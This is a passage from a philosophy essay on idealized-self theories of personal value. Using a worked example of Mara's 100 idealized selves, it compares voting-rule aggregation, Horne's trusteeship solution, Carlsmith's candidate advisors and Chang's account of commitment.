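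Agreement can mislead even when people do have the same reasons. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and put it back. Each sees only her own ball. An observer asks them both whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. If both say "odd", the observer should conclude that it is even, since each would say "odd" only if she had drawn a white ball. The problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers and think again. Fully informed selves have no private information, so the problem doesn't affect them, but it could affect selves whom the theorist has idealized only by making their desires coherent.

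### One dissenting self

Unanimous rejection is also easy to block. Suppose we add a self who gives swindling 100, activism 80, music 50 and teaching 0. She prefers the reverse Borda count to the other rules because it selects swindling. She also prefers the draw to the Borda count, because the Borda count selects teaching. Mara can then no longer discard either the reverse Borda count or the draw by unanimity, even though only one of her 101 selves objects.

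Removing selves can also change whether a rule is dominated. Without the third group, plurality, the runoff and the Borda count all select activism. The second group prefers the draw to activism, so none of these three rules dominates the draw. Averaging would still dominate the draw because it selects teaching, but only if the theorist has included averaging among the rules.

A theorist therefore has to trust the pool of selves before she can rely on its agreement. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) discusses a similar problem, in which several experts put the same value on a risky option but have very different beliefs about what will happen. A decision-maker might doubt that any of them knows much and choose something safer. According to the paper, following unanimous advice is more plausible when she has enough confidence in the panel as a whole. For Mara's selves, this would mean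 confidence that the theorist had used acceptable idealization procedures and had not left any out. If all 100 selves had read the same persuasive novel, their agreement might reflect the novel more than it reflects Mara.

The obvious response to a single eccentric self is to require less than unanimity. Carlsmith seems to have something like this in mind when he discusses eating bricks, since he allows that a few of his idealized selves might want to eat them. But then the theorist has to choose a threshold, and different thresholds remove different rules. The next table shows what happens with Mara's original 100 selves if we discard a rule whenever enough of them prefer some other rule on the ballot.

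| Selves who must prefer another rule | Rules that survive |
|---|---|
| 66 to 100 | Plurality, runoff, Borda count |
| 61 to 65 | Plurality, Borda count |
| 51 to 60 | Borda count |

With a threshold of 60, Mara becomes a teacher. With a threshold of 63, she discards the runoff but keeps plurality, so she can't choose between activism and teaching. The selves will disagree about the threshold for the same reasons they disagree about the rules. The activist selves will want at least 61, while the selves who favour teaching will want 60 or less.

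A high threshold such as 95 per cent overrides a few eccentric selves without deciding close disputes, but it no longer guarantees that any option will survive. Suppose Mara has 20 possible lives, arranged in a circle, and 100 selves in 20 groups of five. Each group starts at a different life and ranks the rest in order around the circle. For each life, 95 selves then prefer the one just before it in the circle. A rule that discards a life whenever 95 selves prefer the same alternative would therefore discard all 20.

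## Letting the actual person choose

Rejecting the dominated options leaves Mara with activism, music and teaching. Horne and Carlsmith both think a theorist needn't look for another rule to decide between them, because the choice belongs to the actual Mara. They disagree about what Mara is choosing and how much authority her idealized selves have once she has chosen.

### The trusteeship solution

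Horne thinks a person should do what one of her idealized selves would want her to do, namely the one she would choose to be if she knew about all of them. Suppose Mara could learn what each of her 100 selves values and how each would have her live. None of them starts with more authority than the others, so Mara gives authority to the one she most wants to become. If she would choose a musical self, she should become a musician, even though 65 selves favour something else.

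Horne calls this the *trusteeship solution*, after the distinction between political representatives who act as delegates, doing what their constituents tell them to do, and those who act as trustees, using their own judgement about their constituents' interests. An idealized self can't be a delegate, because her job is partly to correct Mara's present wishes. Mara also chooses a whole self rather than a single act. She might refuse a year of unpaid work considered on its own, but accept it if she saw how it fitted into an activist self's plan for her life.

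Horne's main objection to a vote among the selves was that Mara might understand the result and still feel no pull towards it. That seems less likely here, since she would be following a single self with a consistent set of reasons, which she chose because it appealed to her. Horne adds that people already deliberate a little like this when they pick a role model or turn down a powerful job because they wouldn't like the person they would have to become.

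In social choice theory, the self Mara chooses is called a dictator. Every dictator passes Koray's self-selection test, so the test couldn't help a theorist choose one. Horne leaves that choice to the actual Mara, which avoids several earlier problems. She needs no common scale, and splitting the second group's paths only shows her more copies of a self she could already choose. She also can't end up with a dominated life, because the self she chooses ranks the life she gets first.

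On the other hand, Mara can't choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Without the third group, she would have to choose between activism and music, even if both remaining groups thought highly of teaching. The result also depends on which selves are in the pool. If one of them favoured swindling, Mara could appoint that self, and Horne is willing to accept such results. Greenie might look at her eco-terrorist self and feel that she had finally found what she wanted.

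### Switching from one self to another

Suppose Mara chooses to follow an activist self's advice on Monday and a musical self's on Tuesday. On both days she does what an idealized self recommends, so it may seem that she can switch whenever she likes without making a mistake.

Horne replies that idealized selves belong to a particular time. Suppose that on Monday Mara sells her piano and joins a campaign, and that she cares about keeping commitments. Monday's musical self recommended music to Mara as she was before she did either. On Tuesday that self is no longer one of her idealized selves, because idealization now starts from someone who has committed to activism. She may have another musical self who takes the commitment and the lost piano into account and still recommends music. If so, Mara can switch to music without making a mistake.

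On this reply, a commitment matters only as much as Mara's own values and what she has already given up make it matter. If she doesn't care about commitments and hasn't sold anything, she can switch freely. She might switch every year, with an idealized self's approval each time, and end up with the life of constant switching that all her selves value at 15. Horne could answer that a fully informed self would know that Mara would give up music within a year, and so wouldn't recommend it. That helps, but it makes what Mara should do now depend on how fickle she will be later.

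### Whether the actual person is fit to choose

Theorists idealize people because actual people are ignorant and confused, but Horne argues that the actual Mara can still make the final choice because the idealization comes first. Every candidate has full information and coherent values, so none of them will tell her to drink petrol. Her confusion can affect only which of several acceptable lives she gets.

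This is a good answer to worries about factual mistakes in the advice, but it is less convincing about mistakes in choosing the adviser. Mara might appoint an activist self because she admires that self's courage, without understanding how lonely the life would be. The theorist could give her a fuller understanding before she chose, but then the chooser would be one more idealized self, like the observer behind the veil of ignorance. Mara would need a better memory and imagination than she has even to keep 100 complete plans of life in mind, and Horne grants that nobody could do it.

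Mara's choice is hypothetical, so this approach works only if there is a fact about what she would choose. Horne concedes that if this is indeterminate too, the original problem remains. It could easily be indeterminate, since she might choose a musical self after a good concert and an activist self after reading the news, much as Carlsmith's Bob would set up a different moral parliament after a different breakfast.

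The order in which she meets the selves could also matter. If her preferences among them were circular and she compared them two at a time, she would end up with whichever she met last, as in a series of majority votes.

If Mara's choice is really a matter of chance, her selves have a reason to object to it. Suppose she would be equally likely to choose each of the three lives if they let her.

| Group | Expected utility of letting Mara choose | Utility of teaching for certain |
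|---|---|---|
| First | 63.3 | 70 |
| Second | 56.7 | 60 |
| Third | 53.3 | 100 |

Every self would rather Mara simply became a teacher than let her choose, just as every self preferred teaching to the random draw. A defender of Horne could reply that this objection applies only when Mara's choice is a matter of chance, since her activist selves would be happy to let her choose if she would definitely choose activism. The defender could also reply that the selves might care who makes the decision. If each of them added 10 points to any life that Mara had chosen for herself, letting her choose would be worth 73.3 to the first group and 66.7 to the second. Both groups would then prefer letting her choose to a life of teaching that she hadn't chosen, so there would be no unanimous objection.

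Horne could also drop the hypothetical choice and give authority to the self Mara actually chooses. Her choice would then settle the answer, whatever her mood had been. But she can't see her idealized selves, so she would have to choose from a rough idea of a few of them. And until she chose, there would be no answer for her to discover.

### Carlsmith's candidate advisors

Carlsmith gives idealized selves less authority than Horne does. He thinks of them as candidate advisors, whom a person may follow to different degrees or not at all. Even after she decides to listen to one, it does not have final authority.

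He reaches this view through a distinction between *passive* and *active* ethics, which he adapts from Ruth Chang. Someone with a passive ethics treats her idealized values as a realist treats objective values, as an existing standard that she has to discover and obey. Someone with an active ethics thinks some of her choices create the standard.

To show what the passive picture leaves out, Carlsmith imagines someone who believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and who then gets full information. By her theory, she should now do whatever she would do in exactly this situation. But she would try to do what she should, so the answer is circular. Anything she does will be right by her theory, so the theory can't help her decide. Carlsmith notes that a version based on desires could avoid the circle, since desires can arise without anyone choosing them.

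Carlsmith thinks people need to make creative choices throughout their reflection, such as whether to trust a persuasive novel, and not only after all the information is in. They may even reject a verdict that every idealization procedure produces. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith responds that the friend could refuse to follow such a self and reject the parts of himself that had led to it.

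Carlsmith's *ghost civilization* illustrates how someone might use idealized selves without obeying them. He first imagines a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time, has unlimited patience, and can replay events to see how they might have gone differently. He trusts this ghost more because it is no cleverer than he is and works alone. He then lets the ghost copy itself, bring in other people, invent new technologies and modify its own mind while other copies keep watch. The ghosts might build a parliament, a vast artificial brain or a whole civilization, and eventually they report what they value.

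If the ghosts' report defined what was valuable for him, he would have to ask which version of their civilization counted and whether it had gone wrong, and the earlier problems would return. If the ghosts are only advisors, he can admire their courage and learn from what they see without settling those questions. He would defer to them readily at first and less readily as they became harder to understand. At some point, whether they had gone wrong would be more a matter for him to decide than a fact to find out.

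For Mara, this means that each of the 40 activist selves is worth listening to. She can take their warnings about injustice seriously, notice that all her idealized selves think fairly well of teaching, and still become a musician. She can also choose teaching as a compromise even if no self ranks it first, which Horne's solution doesn't allow.

Swindling is a harder case for Carlsmith. His reasoning about eating bricks implies that it would be a mistake for Mara. But if a person may reject even her selves' unanimous verdict, Mara can reject theirs on swindling. Carlsmith could reply that swindling would still be a mistake relative to things the actual Mara already cares about, such as her friends' trust. This reply works if she cares about them and continues to. If she creates a new standard that leaves them out, Carlsmith can advise her, but he can't say that she is wrong about her own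 good.

### Chang on commitment

Chang's own account puts firmer limits on creative choice. *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang 2013) describes a woman whose boyfriend, Harry, is in hospital with a full bedpan and no nurse in sight. Before she commits to him, the bedpan seems to be the nurses' problem, but afterwards she may seem to have a reason to empty it herself. The commitment needn't involve a promise, and Harry needn't know about it. People can make the same sort of commitment to a project, such as writing a book.

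Chang argues that to commit is to *will* something to be a reason. She compares this to stipulating that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", which gives the word that meaning for the person who stipulates it. Merely planning to treat Harry's needs as reasons wouldn't be enough. If they weren't already reasons, the woman would be pretending, and if they were, her plan wouldn't explain why.

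Chang grants in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that a power to create reasons by willing them seems mysterious. An idealizing subjectivist may find it less mysterious, since she already believes that a person's attitudes can make things valuable, and Carlsmith counts commitments among those attitudes.

The power has two limits. A person can create a reason only when her *given* reasons, the ones that don't come from her will, don't fully settle how her options compare. And the reason she creates can never reverse the ranking set by her given reasons. Suppose the woman is a doctor close to developing a cancer vaccine, and she has more given reason to keep her kidney than to donate it to Harry. Committing to him can narrow the gap, but she should still keep the kidney. The same limit means that a mafioso can't justify shooting a rival in the kneecaps by willing himself a reason to do it.

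Chang (2021) says in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* that this separates her from the existentialists, who are usually read as denying that there are any binding reasons. Carlsmith describes his own view as closer to existentialism. Chang favours objective values as the source of given reasons, a view a subjectivist can't accept. But she also counts reasons based on desires as given, because people can't simply choose what to desire. So a subjectivist could treat the verdicts of Mara's idealized selves as her given reasons.

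If only unanimous verdicts count, Mara's given reasons favour activism, music and teaching over swindling but don't rank those three against each other. She can then commit to teaching, which makes her pupils' needs a stronger reason for her to teach and so makes teaching what she has most reason to do. Another woman with exactly the same selves could commit to activism. Neither woman can make swindling the best option by willing it. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, uses acts of will to explain such differences, as when one person has most reason to teach, another to work on Wall Street and another to campaign for political causes.

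This seems the best of the three views for Mara, because it leaves her free to choose without giving up the one conclusion all her selves agree on. But it doesn't quite remove the need for an aggregation rule. If the theorist used the Borda count to work out Mara's given reasons, those reasons would already favour teaching, and a commitment to activism couldn't reverse that. How much Mara may decide for herself depends on which rule sets the limits, so the theorist still has to defend unanimity.

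### How a commitment differs from a coin toss

Chang doesn't want Mara's commitment to one of the three lives to be mere picking, like a shopper's choice of a tin of soup, even if Mara can't be mistaken when she commits. Chang imagines a machine that randomly decides which of several acceptable situations each person will face at every moment of life. She argues that if all reasons were given, a life run by the machine would be just as rational as any other, and rational life would be "one very large toss-up".

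Chang thinks there are given reasons for people to commit rather than toss a coin, since committing lets them control what they have most reason to do. But she admits that no reason guides which commitment they make. In her view, asking why someone willed one reason rather than another makes no more sense than asking why "glig" has one stipulated meaning rather than another. Mara's friends may think her choice silly, but there is no neutral point of view from which it is wrong.

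So when Mara commits to teaching, she has no more reason to favour it than someone tossing a coin has to favour heads. Chang suggests that our different reasons "express who we are", but this is hard to apply to Mara. If her commitment expresses values she already has, her idealized selves have presumably taken those values into account and still disagree. If it doesn't, it is unclear what it expresses.

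A better reply is that once Mara has committed to teaching, she has a reason not to drift into something else. Someone who merely goes along with a coin toss has no such reason. If Mara tossed a coin and then committed to the result, her reason to teach would be just as strong, so the important difference is between committing to a life and going along with it, however she came to choose it.

Carlsmith says he has no worked-out account of creative choice, but he expects it to differ from picking because the chooser isn't indifferent. He first called such choices infallible "in a sense". When a reader objected, he agreed that the word might have the wrong implications and added that such choices can still feel like possible mistakes. His example is choosing between creating a world of happy puppies and creating one that only a vastly more intelligent version of himself could appreciate. An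 active ethics can explain some of that feeling. Mara can be wrong about what teaching is like, and she can later wish she had chosen music, even if her choice violated no standard that already existed.

### What a person with settled convictions can lose

Mara might still think it prudent to defer to reflection as much as she can. If different ways of reflecting would all lead her to the same answer, she could miss it by trusting her present convictions. If they would lead to different answers, none of those answers is privileged, so it may seem that she loses nothing by deferring. She should therefore act as if they would all lead to the same answer.

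In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Lukas Gloor replies that this works only for people whose values are still unsettled. Someone with firm convictions can lose by deferring, because she might give up something worth fighting for in exchange for a fairly arbitrary result. He argues that this loss is of the same kind as the possible gain. A convergent answer is attractive because she would feel drawn to it on careful reflection, and she may already feel drawn to her present convictions in that way.

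For example, suppose Mara is already a convinced activist and values the four lives as the first group does. Suppose also that if reflection doesn't converge, deferring is like the random draw. The draw is worth 64.5 to her and activism is worth 100, so she would lose 35.5 points. If reflection does converge, suppose it corrects a mistake and gains her 50 points. Deferring is then worthwhile only if the chance of convergence is more than about 42 per cent. If Mara valued the three lives equally, she would have nothing to lose, and even a small chance of convergence would be enough.

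Someone might object that members of cults have firm convictions too. Gloor excludes people who are making easily identifiable mistakes, which rules out a member who believes false things about the leader, but not one who has his facts right and simply values obedience. The obedient member does have something to lose from reflection by his own standards, though that doesn't make his standards good.

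Another comment on the essay gives a reason to worry about leisurely reflection. Idealized selves usually think while the world is on pause, whereas many people form their moral convictions in response to an emergency. An idealized activist might lose her sense of urgency simply because nothing was urgent while she reflected. The actual Mara, who still lives among the injustices, could reasonably give that self's change of heart less weight.

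Gloor thinks people with firm convictions can still reflect, using conservative procedures that protect those convictions while filling in what they are unsure about. A convinced activist could keep activism fixed and reflect on which injustice to fight. Carlsmith agrees that confidence seems to favour this sort of caution, and thinks that people who are very unsure of their values might reasonably choose it too. Mara has the most to gain from deferring to her idealized selves if she is torn between the three lives, but if those selves are as divided as they are in the table, they will leave the decision to her.
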